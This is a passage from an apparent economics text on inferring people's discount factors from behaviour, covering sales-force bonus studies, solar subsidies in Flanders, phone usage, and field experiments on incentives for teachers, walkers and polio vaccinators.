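Chung and colleagues use a numerical example to show how the response to a bonus depends on distance from the quota. A salesperson chooses effort e, which produces e more units at a cost of 2e². The commission is 10 per unit, and reaching a total of 10 units earns a bonus of 30. Without the bonus, the best effort is 2.5. With it, a salesperson who has already sold 5 units doubles effort to 5 to reach the quota, one who has sold 7 needs only 3, and one who has sold none stays at 2.5 because the bonus is out of reach.

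Adding a delay to the example shows how such behaviour can reveal γ. Suppose the bonus comes two months after the effort. A salesperson who starts from 4 units needs an effort of 6 to earn it, which is worthwhile only if γ² is at least 0.82. Someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 makes the effort, and someone with 0.90 gives up. An observer who knows how much they dislike effort can therefore tell the two apart by seeing how far from the quota each stops trying.

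The records contain signs of such planning. Among salespeople who had completed more than half of their annual quota, sales in November, a month without a bonus, depended on how much of the quota they had completed. Progress made no difference among those who had completed less than half and so had almost no chance of the annual bonus.

Chung and colleagues could observe sales but not effort, so they had to assume how effort leads to sales. They used the sales of independent agents, who earned only commission, to remove seasonal changes in demand. They also made the demanding assumption that salespeople understand how effort affects their chance of reaching a quota but cannot foresee random changes in sales. A salesperson who is too optimistic about December may work less in November, which would appear as impatience in the model.

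The salespeople also had a reason to behave strategically, since a good year might lead to a higher quota. The managers said they avoided this by basing new quotas on the whole group's performance. Chung and colleagues found no sign that reaching the quota one year raised a person's quota the next, or that salespeople moved sales from one quarter to another, so they left both effects out of the model.

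They conclude that bonuses made salespeople more productive, and that the quarterly bonuses mainly helped weaker salespeople keep up with their annual quotas. The comparison was not randomised, because everyone worked under the same plan. The exclusion restriction could also fail in a way that could not be detected from the records. If managers put pressure on people who fall behind, being far from the quota makes a month unpleasant immediately, regardless of how much the person values the later bonus. A later sales-force study by Chung, Kim and Park also uses an exclusion restriction, and allows for present bias.

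Abbring and Daljord list all three studies among those that motivated their work on exclusion restrictions. These restrictions can leave more than one possible discount factor.

### Distrust, lack of cash and wrong expectations

Even if the data single out one discount factor, that factor may reflect something other than patience. De Groote and Verboven tested this by re-estimating the interest rate under different assumptions about the panels and the households' beliefs.

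| Assumption | Estimated interest rate |
|---|---|
| Panels last only about five years | Close to the market rate |
| Panels lose 5 percent of their output each year | Still above the market rate |
| Households expect savings on their electricity bills to end early | Almost unchanged |
| Households expect certificate payments to stop after five years | Close to the market rate |
| Households expect a new fee for using the grid | Slightly higher |
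| Households ignore much of the value of the tax cuts | Still high |
| Households count less than a fifth of the benefits after the panels have paid for themselves | Close to the market rate |

They dismiss the first assumption as unrealistic. The last is plausible, because advertisements and news reports often quote how long panels take to pay for themselves, and many households cannot calculate a present value. Such a household follows a rule of thumb that no single discount factor describes.

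Distrust is the hardest explanation to rule out. Stopping the payments would have been illegal, and the government never did it, but households could not be sure when they bought that the payments would continue. The government did introduce a yearly fee for using the grid in 2015, after a court had rejected an earlier attempt. Households that expected this fee would have had a reason to buy sooner, so allowing for that expectation makes them look less patient.

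A household that discounts at 3 percent but expects the certificate payments to stop after seven years values them about as much as one that discounts at 15 percent and expects them to last the full 20 years. This comparison allows for 2 percent inflation and 1 percent wear a year, as De Groote and Verboven do. Both households would accept the same upfront subsidy in place of the certificates, so the predicted saving does not depend on which explanation is right. The explanation does matter if the government considers a trusted guarantee instead, because a guarantee helps only against distrust, as in the job example. If distrust were the whole problem, the guarantee could save as much as the upfront subsidy, because the government could promise about half as much.

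The subsidy cuts nearly provided a test. In August 2012, the government shortened the guaranteed period for new buyers from 20 years to 10. This makes no difference to a household that expects only seven years of payments, but it lowers the value of the certificates by about 15 percent for a household that trusts the government and discounts at 15 percent. However, the certificate price fell from €210 to €90 at the same time, which confounds the comparison.

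When De Groote and Verboven estimated a separate monthly discount factor for the certificates, it was 0.993, compared with 0.903 for the tax cuts and savings on electricity bills. This is evidence against distrust of the certificates in particular, because households that mainly distrusted the promise to buy their certificates should have discounted them more steeply than the other benefits. However, the 0.903 estimate is imprecise, and the difference is just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.058).

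Lack of cash can also look like impatience, because a household with no savings may turn down a good investment it cannot pay for, even if it cares a great deal about later years. But credit was available to many in Flanders, where mortgage rates were between 3.6 and 5.3 percent and the government subsidised loans for green investments from 2009 to 2011. When De Groote and Verboven let the discount factor vary with local income and other characteristics, the estimated interest rate was between 13.3 and 16.9 percent for 90 percent of households. If lack of cash were the main cause, poorer neighbourhoods would probably look much less patient than richer ones. However, this calculation would miss differences within a neighbourhood, and some households may have been unable to borrow.

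The main alternative explanation for the apparent impatience in the phone study is that customers did not know how many minutes they had left. Yao and colleagues assume that customers knew this and also knew how much their need for calls varied. *Cellular Service Demand*, a study of other phone users, found that they paid little attention to their remaining minutes and made predictable mistakes because of biased beliefs about their own usage. Customers who do not track their balance will not save minutes early in the month, and a model that assumes they track it will make them look impatient. Some customers in Yao and colleagues' sample must have been paying attention, because usage slowed near the limit. But a mixture of patient customers who kept track and others who did not could produce a similar pattern.

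All three studies infer patience from choices and assume what people expected. Researchers can instead control the expectations. Yao and colleagues describe a study in which Jean-Pierre Dubé and colleagues told participants what the future market for a product would look like, then asked when they would buy. Because the researchers supplied the expectations, they could estimate the discount factor separately. The drawback is that participants made hypothetical choices about future years in a single session. A government could combine the two methods by asking buyers how likely they think promised payments are to continue and comparing their answers with what they do.

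### Incentives tested in the field

Some researchers have also compared a model's predictions with people's responses to new incentives. In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, Misra and Nair (2011) studied 87 salespeople at an American contact lens maker. According to Chung and colleagues, the company's old plan discouraged effort by paying nothing extra for sales above a ceiling and by raising a salesperson's quota after good results, which is the ratchet effect.

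Misra and Nair estimated each salesperson's preferences and used the resulting model to recommend a pay plan without quotas. The company adopted it, revenue rose by about 9 percent, and behaviour changed broadly as predicted. Because the whole sales force switched to the new plan, the study could only compare earlier and later periods, so other changes in the market may have contributed.

This success is weak evidence about the salespeople's patience, because Misra and Nair assumed a discount factor instead of estimating it. The assumed value affected their estimate of the cost of effort, which they inferred from behaviour under the old plan, where working hard affected later quotas. Under the new plan, a sale earned the same commission whenever it came, so the salespeople had much less reason to think ahead, and a model with the wrong γ could have predicted their response fairly well. The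 company also removed the incentive whose effects were hardest to predict, which may be a more reliable use of such a model than fine-tuning a deferred bonus.

In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) report a randomised experiment in single-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, India. In 57 schools, teachers proved their attendance with dated photographs, and their monthly pay rose with each day they attended beyond a minimum. Teachers in the 56 comparison schools kept a fixed salary. Teacher absence was 21 percent in the incentive schools and 42 percent in the comparison schools.

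Duflo and colleagues model a teacher who decides each day whether to come in, knowing that the day may count towards that month's pay. A teacher who is too far below the minimum near the end of a month has no financial reason to attend, but gets one again on the first day of the next. This change helps separate the effect of money from a teacher's general willingness to work. When fitted to teachers who had the incentive, the model predicted attendance reasonably well, both without the incentive and under a different pay rule that the schools introduced after the experiment.

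These tests are harder than matching the data used for the estimates, because the model had to predict behaviour under incentives it had not been fitted to. The results support the model's account of how teachers weigh pay against a day off, but they do not test an estimate of γ, because the model ignores discounting within a month. The photographs also changed how closely the schools monitored their teachers, so a comparison with unmonitored teachers cannot completely separate the effect of pay from the effect of monitoring.

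Impatience about money and impatience about effort call for different incentives. In *Designing Incentives for Impatient People*, Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker tested incentives for both in a randomised trial with about 3,200 people in India who had diabetes or were at high risk of it. The participants wore pedometers, and most could earn small payments for walking 10,000 steps a day. Some were paid for each day they reached the target, while others were paid only if they reached it on at least four or five days in the week.

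A simple case shows why the second arrangement can work for impatient people. Suppose the effort of a walk is as unpleasant as losing 1 unit of money on the day, that tomorrow's effort counts only half as much today, and that money is not discounted. If each day's walk is paid separately, the payment has to be at least 1. If the person is paid only for walking on both days, the total has to be at least 1.5, which covers the effort of today's walk plus half of tomorrow's. Tomorrow, the second walk will earn the whole 1.5, so the person goes through with it. The designer pays 0.75 per walk instead of 1. A person who counts tomorrow's effort in full would need 2 in total, so the arrangement saves money only with impatient people.

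The results fit this reasoning. Requiring several days a week worked better for participants who had initially seemed impatient about effort than for those who had seemed more patient. Paying more often made little difference. If these people had discounted money like the phone customers, at 10 percent a week, a payment four weeks away would have lost a third of its value, and paying sooner should have helped noticeably. At the solar households' rate, it would have lost about 1 percent. The trial therefore supports a prediction about who responds to which incentive, and making that prediction doesn't require anyone's exact discount factor.

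In *Using Preference Estimates to Customize Incentives*, Andreoni, Callen and colleagues (2023) used estimates of each person's time preferences to tailor that person's incentives. They worked with polio vaccinators in Lahore, Pakistan, who had to divide a fixed amount of work between two days. The researchers varied how much an attempted vaccination on the second day counted compared with one on the first, and inferred each vaccinator's discounting from the split they chose. They designed the incentives to make vaccinators spread their work evenly.

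Suppose the effort required for a day's work rises with the square of the number of attempts. A vaccinator with discount factor γ then wants to minimise x² + γy², where x and y are the attempts on the first and second day. If an attempt on the second day counts for R attempts on the first, the best split satisfies x/y = γ/R, so the vaccinator divides the work evenly when R = γ. For example, if γ is 0.9, each attempt put off to the second day should earn 0.9 of the credit for an attempt on the first.

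In a second round, the researchers randomly chose some vaccinators to receive a rate tailored to their estimated discounting and assigned the others a rate without regard to it. Vaccinators with tailored rates divided their work more evenly, although the improvement was moderate. Of the studies here, this comes closest to a direct test of whether a designer can measure people's discounting and then use it to set their incentives.

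The design also rules out distrust of the payment as an explanation for how the vaccinators divided the work, because they earned the same bonus for completing it under any split. Wrong expectations could still explain their choices. A vaccinator who always expects tomorrow to be easier puts off work just as an impatient one does, and the same tailored rate corrects both. If someone convinced them both that tomorrow would be just as hard, the rate would stop working only for the one who had expected an easier day.
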